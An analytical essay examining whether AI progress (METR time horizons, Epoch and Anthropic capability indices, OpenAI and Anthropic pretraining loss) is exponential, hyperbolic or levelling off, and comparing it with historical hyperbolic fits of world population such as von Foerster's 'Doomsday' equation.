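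People don't have infinite horizons on METR's tasks either. According to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a curve fitted to the results of METR's human testers gives them a 50% horizon of 98 minutes and predicts a success rate of about 3% on month-long tasks. METR doesn't treat this as a fair measure of human ability, because the testers had weak incentives to persist with long tasks.

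The same analysis proposes a different measure: the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than the testers. It is the point at which their two fitted curves cross:

log₂(t) = (α_AI − α_human)/(β_AI − β_human)

An infinite horizon is easy to reach here. If the model has the higher α and its β falls to the human value, the denominator becomes zero. This can happen even if the model fails nearly every month-long task, as long as people fail slightly more often. GPT-5's curve crossed the human curve at about 4.5 hours.

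*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* then compares the curves using Akaike weights, which add up to 1 and measure the relative support for each formula after a penalty for extra parameters.

| Measure | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% horizon | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Horizon relative to human testers | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The first row is close to a tie, partly because this analysis leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3, the early models that provide the strongest evidence against a hyperbola. METR had to test GPT-2 with a different setup and used a substitute for the original GPT-3, so there are reasons to leave them out. But a result that depends on two points is fragile, and the analysis includes a caution.

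The second row strongly supports a hyperbola, and the next model's result seemed to confirm it. Claude Opus 4.5 had a β of 0.40, close to the human 0.38, and a relative horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released a few days earlier, had a relative horizon of 440 minutes. But if better-motivated people would succeed on half of the 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, the figure for Opus 4.5 drops to 36 minutes, slightly below its predecessor's. A measure this sensitive to one assumption about the human testers can't date anything precisely. It would reach infinity when AI overtook a particular group of people on a particular kind of task. That would be an important event, but it wouldn't show that AI was improving at an ever faster rate.

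*AI 2027* applied its superexponential to the ordinary 80% horizon. In a discussion that tdo started after GPT-5's release, one reader pointed out that the scenario's line reached four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes. Of the models METR had measured by the end of 2025, Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon, and its 80% horizon was about 27 minutes. METR's 80% figures are less reliable than its 50% ones, but 27 minutes is only about a ninth of what the scenario's line showed. Naam calculates that the scenario's curve is more than 100 times too high for real work inside OpenAI and Google. These misses count against the curve in *AI 2027*, but they don't exclude a superexponential that starts lower or bends more gently.

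### An S-curve with its bend in the past

By contrast, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, University of Pennsylvania, February 2026) argued that growth is slower than exponential. The paper fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and placed the inflection point, where growth stops getting steeper, at 6 June 2025. On that reading, AI progress had already begun to level off.

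The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to raw horizons, while METR fits its exponential to the logarithms of horizons. This mismatch favoured the S-curve, which plateaus, just as it had favoured the hyperbola six months earlier. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that their curve has more parameters.

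They say little about the ceiling such a curve implies, which is twice its height at the inflection point. METR's estimates for the leading models on either side of June 2025 were 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, so a curve with its inflection in that month levels off between three and four hours. METR had already put Opus 4.5 above that range in December, but the paper's data ended with the model before it. Opus 4.6 came out in the same week as the paper, and even the bottom of the 95% interval Cotra gives for that model's horizon, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling.

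In their second model, Ge and colleagues treated a system's capability as the quality of its base model multiplied by the quality of the reasoning that developers add in later training. Each factor follows its own S-curve. They dated the inflection point for base models to November 2024 and for reasoning to June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

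When quantities are multiplied together, their percentage growth rates add. Suppose three technologies are all in their early phase, and each contributes one doubling a year. Together they give three doublings a year, which falls to two, then one, then none as they level off in turn. Over any short period the growth looks exponential, but it slows in steps unless someone invents a fourth technology. Ge and colleagues prove a general version of this for any number of evenly spaced S-curves. On their account, extending METR's straight line assumes that breakthroughs will keep arriving in time to replace the ones that have run out.

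That is a reasonable description of how a long exponential could arise, and it makes the plateau conditional. But horizons hadn't flattened by November 2026, when the reported doubling time was 3.6 months. Either reasoning had much more room to improve than the fit suggested, or something new was driving growth. The model allows for both, and curve fitting can't predict whether another breakthrough is coming. Ge and colleagues leave that question to experts in the field, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. The later version, at the International Conference on Machine Learning, has a less cautious title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

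Alexander replied in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, where he listed the paper first among S-curves that people had announced too early. Next came energy forecasts that kept showing solar power levelling off, then United Nations projections that kept showing birth rates levelling off while actual rates continued to fall. He agrees that every exponential must end, but objects that forecasters tend to place the end at the time they are forecasting.

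For someone with no model of the causes, he recommends the rule from his geyser example. If the trend began in 2019, it had lasted about seven years, so the median guess is another seven. The chance that it ends within two years is

1 − 7/(7 + 2) = 22%

A list of premature predictions that a trend would end can't show how often such predictions are right, because it leaves out the correct ones. The airspeed record, Alexander's own example, did flatten once the last engine design reached its limits and nobody wanted to pay for a better one. His rule also doesn't support the superexponential in *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote, because it gives a reason to expect a trend to continue in its present form but no reason to expect it to speed up.

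### One change of slope or constant acceleration

Time horizons have grown faster since 2024 than before. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. These shrinking doubling times look like hyperbolic growth, but they could also come from a single switch from slower to faster exponential growth.

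METR's estimates for different starting dates can cause the same confusion. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR found shorter doubling times for later starting dates. Suppose horizons doubled every seven months until the end of 2023 and every three months for the next two years, with no other change. The average doubling time up to the end of 2025 would then depend on the starting date.

| Start of the period | Average doubling time |
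|---|---|
| January 2019 | 5.1 months |
| January 2023 | 3.7 months |
| January 2024 | 3 months |

The figures fall steadily although growth accelerated only once, because the longer periods mix the old rate with the new one.

Developers began training models to reason with reinforcement learning in 2024, which could have raised the growth rate once without making it keep rising. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three metrics, mostly in programming and mathematics, which suit this kind of training. *METR Time Horizons* estimates the new growth rate at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets and developers can no longer expand it so quickly. The rate reported in November 2026 was also tenfold a year, so neither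 the slowdown nor any further acceleration had appeared by then.

The data since 2024 can't yet distinguish a new exponential from a slightly hyperbolic curve. An exponential through METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 reaches a time horizon of 40 hours in October 2026. A hyperbola through the same points, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, gets there in August 2026. The estimates are too imprecise to detect a difference of less than three months, because the interval for a single model can span a factor of twelve.

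The two curves separate quickly after that. At the end of 2027, the exponential gives a horizon of about three working months, and the hyperbola gives more than a century. METR could tell them apart without a precise measurement if it had some tasks long enough to show whether models still fail at a year's work. The title of Kinniment and colleagues' November update refers partly to the growing difficulty of such measurements, so even this test may be hard to run.

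A single exponential since 2019 now fits worse than it did in early 2025, because recent models lie above the old line. An exponential with one bend fits well and has a plausible cause. A sharp hyperbola does not fit the data, and a gentle one remains possible but is not clearly supported. The present rate may not continue, since a trend that has changed slope once, for reasons people only partly understand, can change again in either direction.

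### Five metrics and a Tuesday in 2034

*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* is the least serious of these exercises, but it shows most clearly how a fitted singularity can arise. It fits hyperbolas with q = 1 to five series: scores on MMLU (a test of general knowledge), tokens per dollar, the time between major model releases, the share of code that AI writes, and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI.

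For each series, the blogger tried many possible singularity dates and looked for one that fitted better than the dates on either side. Four of the five series had no such date. Their fit kept improving as the date got later, because a hyperbola whose singularity is very far away is practically a straight line over the period with data. Only the count of papers had a best date, so the forecast depended entirely on it. Without that series, the predicted singularity moved to the last date in the search. Correcting three wrong test scores didn't change the forecast.

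Some of the straight lines mean little. Test scores can't exceed 100%, so they could never follow a hyperbola for long. The blogger took the logarithm of tokens per dollar before fitting, so a straight line there means exponential growth. For the share of code, the blogger fitted a formula with two adjustable numbers to two data points, and such a formula can match any two points exactly.

The count of papers doesn't establish a hyperbola either, because the blogger never fitted an exponential to it. A hyperbola with a finite date will tend to fit any upward-curving series better than a straight line does. Even on a short stretch of perfectly exponential data, the best-fitting hyperbola of this type has its singularity about three doubling times after the middle of the data, and that date moves later each time new data come in. The blogger acknowledges that only the paper count, which measures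 researchers' excitement about AI, curves towards a finite date, and that none of the series measuring the machines does.

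## Composite scores and pretraining loss

Time horizons come from a single collection of tasks, mostly in software, and the best models can now do nearly all of them. Two other measures help check the trend. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, and pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text before any further training. In 2026 they led to different conclusions about whether progress had sped up.

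### How the index works

Since no single benchmark suits both weak and strong models, the research group Epoch AI built ECI from over three dozen benchmarks, with at least four scores for each model. It links them through item response theory, which *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes as a way to put models and benchmarks on one scale even when most models have taken only some of the tests. The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is

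score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A fitting program searches for the values of θ, a and b that best reproduce all the known scores. Suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 130 and 150, and a is 0.2 for both.

| Model's ability | Score on the easier benchmark | Score on the harder benchmark |
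|---|---|---|
| 120 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 130 | 50% | 2% |
| 140 | 88% | 12% |
| 150 | 98% | 50% |
| 160 | 99.8% | 88% |

An easier benchmark separates the weaker models, and a harder one separates the stronger models. Results from models tested on both link the two benchmarks, so GPT-4 and a model from 2026 can be scored on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

The formula depends on θ and b only through their difference, so adding 50 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions the same. Doubling them all and halving a would also change nothing. Epoch AI fixes the scale by convention, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

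Anthropic has its own version, AECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. AECI and ECI scores aren't interchangeable. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, scores 179.4 on AECI and 174 on ECI.

### The steeper slope since 2024

According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that. Epoch AI warns that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. Its later analysis separates reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, from other models. The best scores among reasoning models have risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. The best scores among other models rose by 6 points a year.

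In November 2026, according to the newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it soon afterwards. A straight line through the reasoning-model records up to June 2026 gives about 168 for Fable 5.2's release date, so the new record was about six points above the trend, or five months ahead of it. The uncertainty on such scores is of similar size. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, the record holder in June, ran from 159.3 to 165.8.

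In its April 2026 report *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI tested whether progress had changed pace on four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early part of each series and scored each curve on how well it predicted the next six months. They then added one more observation and repeated the test. This method gives flexible curves no automatic advantage, unlike the S-curve and hyperbola comparisons, where the same points were used to fit and judge the curves.

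Progress accelerated on ECI, time horizons and mathematics. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions overall. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep getting steeper also predicted well, so the test doesn't establish what shape the acceleration takes.

A single straight line fit WeirdML V2 best. This benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and AI companies haven't concentrated their reinforcement learning on working under such restrictions. That would explain the missing break if reinforcement learning caused the breaks elsewhere. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a small break may have gone undetected.

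### What a change of scale leaves alone

Since 2024, ECI has risen in a straight line while time horizons have grown exponentially. There is no contradiction, because, as dprkay (2026) notes in *dprkay's Shortform*, a linear rise in ECI corresponds to an exponential rise in time horizon. Horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, or 3.3 doublings, while ECI has gained 14 points. Each doubling therefore goes with about 4.2 points:

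horizon = H₀·2^(s/4.2)

where s is the number of points gained since the horizon was H₀.

Neither scale has a natural unit of ability. The distance between two ECI scores depends on the formula that links ability to test results, and a different formula could fit about as well while stretching some parts of the scale. Time horizons are measured in minutes of human labour, but Nguyen and Fithian found that equal multiples of that time aren't equal steps for AI.

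Whether capability appears to approach a singularity can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a model's score rises by 10 points a year. If the score is converted with 2^((score − 130)/10), the result doubles every year. If it is converted with 50/(180 − score), the result grows without bound as the score approaches 180.

| Year | Score | First conversion | Second conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
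| 0 | 130 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 140 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 150 | 4 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 160 | 8 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 170 | 16 | 5 |
| 5 | 180 | 32 | infinite |

The same progress can be linear, exponential or hyperbolic, depending on the scale used to measure it. The conversion that makes it hyperbolic looks contrived, but the time horizon relative to human testers behaves similarly, because it becomes infinite when a model reaches a finite level of ability. A finite-time singularity in a score is meaningful only if an infinite score would correspond to something in the world.

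A test for hyperbolic growth also depends on which quantity is fitted. Epoch AI fitted its hyperbola to the logarithm of the time horizon, while Kwa and colleagues had fitted theirs to the horizon itself. If the logarithm follows a hyperbola, the horizon grows far faster as t approaches T than any curve of the form C/(T − t)^q.

All three columns in the table still put the models in the same order. A model that lags another by a year on one scale also lags it by a year on the others. Converting between scales also preserves sudden breaks. If a score rises at speed v₁ just before some date and v₂ just after it, converting to another smooth scale multiplies both speeds by the same number, so the ratio v₂/v₁ is unchanged. However, a suitable conversion can straighten or reverse a gradual bend.

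A break on one measure could still come from unevenness in its scale, such as the stretch where the difficulty of METR's tasks is nearly flat, which models were passing through in 2024. ECI is evidence against that explanation, because it doesn't use human completion times and its growth also sped up that year. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the ECI break to April 2024, with a 90% increase in slope, and the time-horizon break to October, with a 40% increase. Those figures are too far apart to describe the same event measured twice, but both breaks roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models.

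Agreement between benchmarks is limited evidence. dprkay suggests that ECI may be biased towards straight lines, because people design new benchmarks in response to what models can already do, and companies train models in response to benchmarks. A measure not designed around recent models would be more independent.

### Pretraining loss and why it should fall more slowly

Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, comes close to being such a measure. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, it is the average of the pretraining penalty, −log p, over every token in a test text:

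loss = −(1/n)·(log p₁ + log p₂ + ... + log pₙ)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. GPT-6.2 Astra's base model has a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's test, which makes its perplexity 2.14. On average, its uncertainty about the next token is slightly greater than that of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

A good predictor can also compress text, since an ideal code needs −log₂ p bits for a token with probability p. A loss of 0.761 corresponds to 1.10 bits per token, compared with 1.30 for GPT-4o, whose loss was 0.904. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most methods in modern AI only harness intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large dataset, and that progress in compression is therefore central to progress in AI.

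Researchers can forecast the loss fairly well from the computing power used in training. A standard scaling law has the form

L = E + A/C^α

where L is the loss, C is the computing power, and A and α are constants for a given recipe. E is a floor that no amount of computing power gets below, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Only the part above the floor shrinks. Suppose it is 0.4 and each year's growth in computing power removes a tenth of it. The loss falls by 0.040 in the first year, 0.036 in the second and 0.032 in the third, and by about 0.015 in the tenth. Exponential growth in computing power therefore produces a curve that flattens.

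### Thirteen base models from OpenAI

AI companies rarely publish their models' losses because the figures would help competitors judge their progress. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Pachocki hoped that companies would use such figures to agree on limits to the pace of AI development.

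The curve steepened. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected straight lines to it. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. They left out an unreleased model from November with an even lower loss of 0.732. METR later put the speedup at 4 to 10 times, depending on how the lines are fitted, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll.

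The two-line fit assumes one sudden change, and nine months of data can't show whether the fall is still getting faster. The size of the change is more puzzling. In the scaling law, how fast the loss falls is proportional to the growth rate of log C. For the loss to fall seven times as fast, log C must therefore grow at least seven times as fast, even if C counts better methods as extra computing power. If this effective computing power had been growing fourfold a year, it would now need to grow about 19,000-fold a year.

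For comparison, Patel and Han (2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*) trained small models with the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved the models as much as a 12-fold increase in computing power would have, and better model designs as much as a 3.7-fold increase. Together these gains equal a 44-fold increase over six years, or slightly less than a doubling each year. Large models may behave differently, and company recipes are secret, but it is not plausible that research produced a 19,000-fold gain each year. Something else must explain much of the break, most likely something in the slow period before it.

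### Why the loss fell faster

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research, and then used computing power that had built up in the meantime. OpenAI is widely thought to have failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, long enough for even the largest training runs, which outside estimates put at three or four months. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis but doesn't claim to know that it is true.

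The published losses fit this account. The blogger thezvi (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, though they came out almost three years apart. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the loss fell by 0.143, an average of 0.057 a year. If the improvements were just late, that average is a better guide to the underlying pace than either 0.022 or 0.156. If gw's account is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

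More computing power is part of gw's explanation and could matter more than gw thinks. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the fall came from bigger runs. OpenAI hasn't published one. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Anthropic's recent models have improved mostly through better methods, though finding those methods also takes a lot of computing power.

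AI systems may be speeding up the research, which is the possibility that matters most for an intelligence explosion. This is plausible for pretraining in particular. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's point that many past improvements in training data look like ones an automated researcher could find by trial and error. But dprkay guesses that better methods take three to six months to show up in a pretrained model, so a break in February 2026 would require AI to have been contributing heavily by the autumn of 2025. Faster research would also have to explain why OpenAI's loss changed course much more sharply than Anthropic's. METR has studied AI's contribution from inside Anthropic, but the company redacted the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

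Finally, the break could be an artefact of measurement. thezvi reports that Toby Ord worries about this with the shape of OpenAI's curve. thezvi doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. Suppose a passage has a total penalty of 900. Its loss per token is 0.90 if it is divided into 1,000 tokens, but 1.00 if it is divided into 900 longer ones, although the model predicts the passage equally well. Such a change could have hidden real progress in 2024 and made the early part of the curve too flat, but it couldn't have caused the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

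The choice of text is a more serious concern. A model trained on more code will predict OpenAI's code better without necessarily improving at anything else, and Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix among the adjustments behind pretraining gains. A second company's curve, measured on different text, helps check for this effect.

### Anthropic's curve

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supplied a series of pretraining losses on 4 December 2026. Their levels can't be compared with OpenAI's because the test texts differ. 机器之心 lists the losses model by model.

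| Date | Model | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Claude 1 | 0.313 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 0.295 |
| June 2024 to February 2025 | Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 0.250 |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 |
| November 2026 | Internal model | 0.225 |

From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, the loss fell by about 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to the internal model, it fell by 0.025 in about seven months, or 0.043 a year, which is roughly twice as fast. If the endpoint is Fable 5.2 instead, the rate is 0.022 a year, hardly faster than before. Using the internal model probably exaggerates the change, since it compares a release date with the date of a model that customers don't have yet.

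According to Techkoll, METR similarly thinks that Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR suggests that part of the difference comes from the earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. This supports gw's explanation for most of OpenAI's sevenfold change, but a smaller acceleration at both companies is still possible, and AI assistance might have caused it.

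### Why composite scores did not break with it

The trend in OpenAI's loss bent sharply in February 2026. If ability were a smooth function of loss, the trend in ECI would have bent just as sharply, because a smooth function preserves the ratio of the slopes just before and after a sudden break. Techkoll reports no break at that time in either ECI or METR's own composite, the METR Capability Index, so ability cannot be a smooth function of loss.

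Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. The scores Anthropic published for OpenAI's models, as 机器之心 reports them, show how much the loss leaves out.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
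| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

From GPT-4o to o3, AECI rose by 22 points while the loss barely moved. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on AECI. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their AECI scores were 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

METR researchers proposed an explanation for the missing break in a 5 December note, which METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. According to Techkoll's summary, they think that models differ both in how well they predict each token and in how effectively they use many output tokens. Composite scores reward both abilities because models can write as much as they need, and OpenAI's models have relied on the two in different proportions over time. Suppose better prediction contributed 2 of the 14 ECI points gained in 2025 and better use of output tokens contributed 12. If prediction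 then contributed 9 points in 2026 and use of output tokens contributed 5, the total gain would still be 14, even though prediction's contribution had more than quadrupled.

This works arithmetically, but it requires the gains from reasoning to have slowed at about the time pretraining improved. That could be a coincidence, or the result of a company moving people and chips from reasoning to pretraining. Alternatively, the better base models may not have had their full effect yet. November's record ECI scores were above the old trend, and a few more months of scores may show a late bend.

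### One speed-up per company

The best score from any company can show a break that a given company's progress doesn't. The LessWrong user nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), separates the ECI frontier by company and finds that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's, with no matching change for Anthropic. Anthropic's break came in late 2025. Each company's slope roughly doubled once and was about constant before and after. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster before its break, so it is now improving faster than OpenAI and has caught up.

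People have attributed the second break to coding agents that help with AI research. Nobody offered that explanation for the first break, when agents were much weaker. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning may have caused both breaks, with Anthropic adopting it a year later.

Two separate speed-ups can look like continuous acceleration. Suppose two companies start with the same score. Company A gains 7 points in the first year and 14 points a year after that. Company B gains 9 points a year for two years and 18 points a year after that. The higher of the two scores rises by 9, 12, 15 and then 18 points over the first four years, although each company sped up only once.

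| Year | Company A | Company B | Best score | Gain in the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 130 | 130 | |
| 1 | 137 | 139 | 139 | 9 |
| 2 | 151 | 148 | 151 | 12 |
| 3 | 165 | 166 | 166 | 15 |
| 4 | 179 | 184 | 184 | 18 |

Each company changed pace only once, but the best score gains 9, 12, 15 and then 18 points in successive years, which looks like steady acceleration. After that it would gain 18 points every year, while someone who fitted a curve to the first four years would expect gains of 21 and then 24.

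The public ECI scores support the claim about Anthropic. Its scores rose by about 12 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, and by about 25 points in the year from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to Claude Fable 5.2. The case is weaker for OpenAI. Its best scores rose by about 16 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, then by about 12 points in the next seven months, or 21 a year. Each score is uncertain by about three points, so the faster rate may be noise or a second speed-up.

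The cause of the break in Anthropic's trend is also less clear than its date. The 7.6-point jump to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with no change in loss, came in February 2025, so reinforcement learning was already raising Anthropic's scores months before the slope changed. nostalgebraist's explanation holds only if Anthropic greatly expanded reinforcement learning later that year.

dprkay redrew Anthropic's AECI scores several ways and found that the answer depends on which models are included. METR's line for the recent period rises by 29 points a year. A one-time jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, matches the scores quite well too. dprkay's own guess is that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice that pace. A series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, would amount to superexponential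 growth in time horizons.

The newest scores point that way, but there are very few of them. Anthropic's internal models scored 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November, rising at about 42 points a year. dprkay warns that the error bars on AECI are very big, and that the share of computing power going to reinforcement learning may already be too high to double again. If each company speeds up only once, Anthropic's scores should return to rising steadily by about 25 to 30 points a year in 2027.

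## Long-run series of population and output

The AI measurements cover only a few years, too few to tell a gentle hyperbola from an exponential. Estimates of world population and output go back thousands of years, and the growth rates of both rose over most of that time. Researchers have fitted hyperbolas to both series. The most famous forecast based on these fits gave a date that has now passed.

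### Friday, 13 November 2026

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in the journal *Science*. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because animals compete for food and space. Von Foerster's team suggested that people might be different, since they can communicate and join forces against nature, so a larger population might grow faster. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population over nearly two thousand years and got

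N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. This is very nearly the ordinary hyperbola, with q = 0.99 and a growth exponent of 2.01.

In 1900 there were 126.87 years left. Raising that to the power 0.99 gives 120.9, and dividing 179 billion by 120.9 gives a population of 1.48 billion. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) lists 1.63 billion for that year. In 2020 only 6.87 years were left, and the same calculation gives 26.6 billion, but the real population was still under 8 billion. The United Nations dates the 8 billion mark to 15 November 2022, according to DataReportal's *Digital 2026*. The other population figures in the table are also Kremer's.

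| Year | Formula | Population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 million | 170 million |
| 1000 | 187 million | 265 million |
| 1700 | 580 million | 610 million |
| 1800 | 833 million | 900 million |
| 1900 | 1.48 billion | 1.63 billion |
| 1960 | 2.79 billion | 3.02 billion |
| 1990 | 5.03 billion | 5.33 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | under 8 billion |

From 1700 to 1990, the formula's estimates are about 3% to 11% below every figure Kremer lists, a close fit given that 1990 was three decades beyond the data. The fit is much worse for ancient times, though nobody knows those populations precisely.

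Nobody should have taken the exact day seriously. The fitted date had an error of plus or minus 5.5 years, and the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (*Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, 2026) that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Rocha (*Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, 2026) recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster, who meant it partly as a joke and partly as a call to limit population growth before finite resources did. On the day, the world had about 8.3 billion people, and *World population* (Statistics Times, 2026) gives a UN projection of 0.83% growth for the year.

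Accounts differ on when population growth left the curve. The historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), puts it at around 1993, while *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) dates the start of the divergence to soon after 1960. Much of the difference comes from whether one looks at the size of the population or how fast it was growing.

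| Decade | Yearly growth on the formula | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 1.38% | 1.82% |
| 1960s | 1.60% | 2.02% |
| 1970s | 1.91% | 1.86% |
| 1980s | 2.38% | 1.81% |

Population growth fell below the formula's rate in the 1970s, but population had grown faster than the formula in the previous two decades, so it stayed above the predicted level until the mid-1990s. The title of Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", was therefore correct, although growth had been below the formula's rate for about a decade. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds that population was still ahead in 1994. The growth rate thus shows the end of hyperbolic growth earlier than the level does, because the level can stay on schedule for many years after the acceleration has stopped.

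The trend ended because people chose to have fewer children, not because of famine or overcrowding. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. The United Nations (2024) expects population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a peak of only 9 billion in 2056, according to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026).

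Later fits gave other dates. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, put it at 2030 and noted that 2030, 2040 and 2050 were all compatible with the data up to 2000, with only small changes to q. Because the data after 2000 no longer follow the hyperbola, Yakovenko forecast a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030 instead of a singularity. That peak already looks too low, since the World Bank series behind the fit stood at 8.06 billion in 2023 and growth of 0.83% a year would take it past 8.23 billion by mid-2026.

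### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster's team had little economics behind their curve. Kremer derived it from two assumptions about how technology and population affect each other. Output Y depends on the level of technology A and the population N, while the amount of land is fixed:

Y = A·N^α

With α at about 2/3, doubling the population on the same land less than doubles output, so income per person falls. The first assumption, from Thomas Malthus, is that whenever income per person rises above a certain level, population grows until income falls back to that level. Technology then determines the size of the population, and a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

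The other assumption is that everyone has the same chance of inventing something. An invention costs the same to make however many people go on to use it, so twice as many people produce twice as many ideas for everyone. The growth rate of technology is therefore g·N, where g measures how inventive each person is. Combining the two gives

dN/dt = g/(1 − α)·N²

which is a hyperbola with growth exponent 2. More people have more ideas, and the ideas feed more people.

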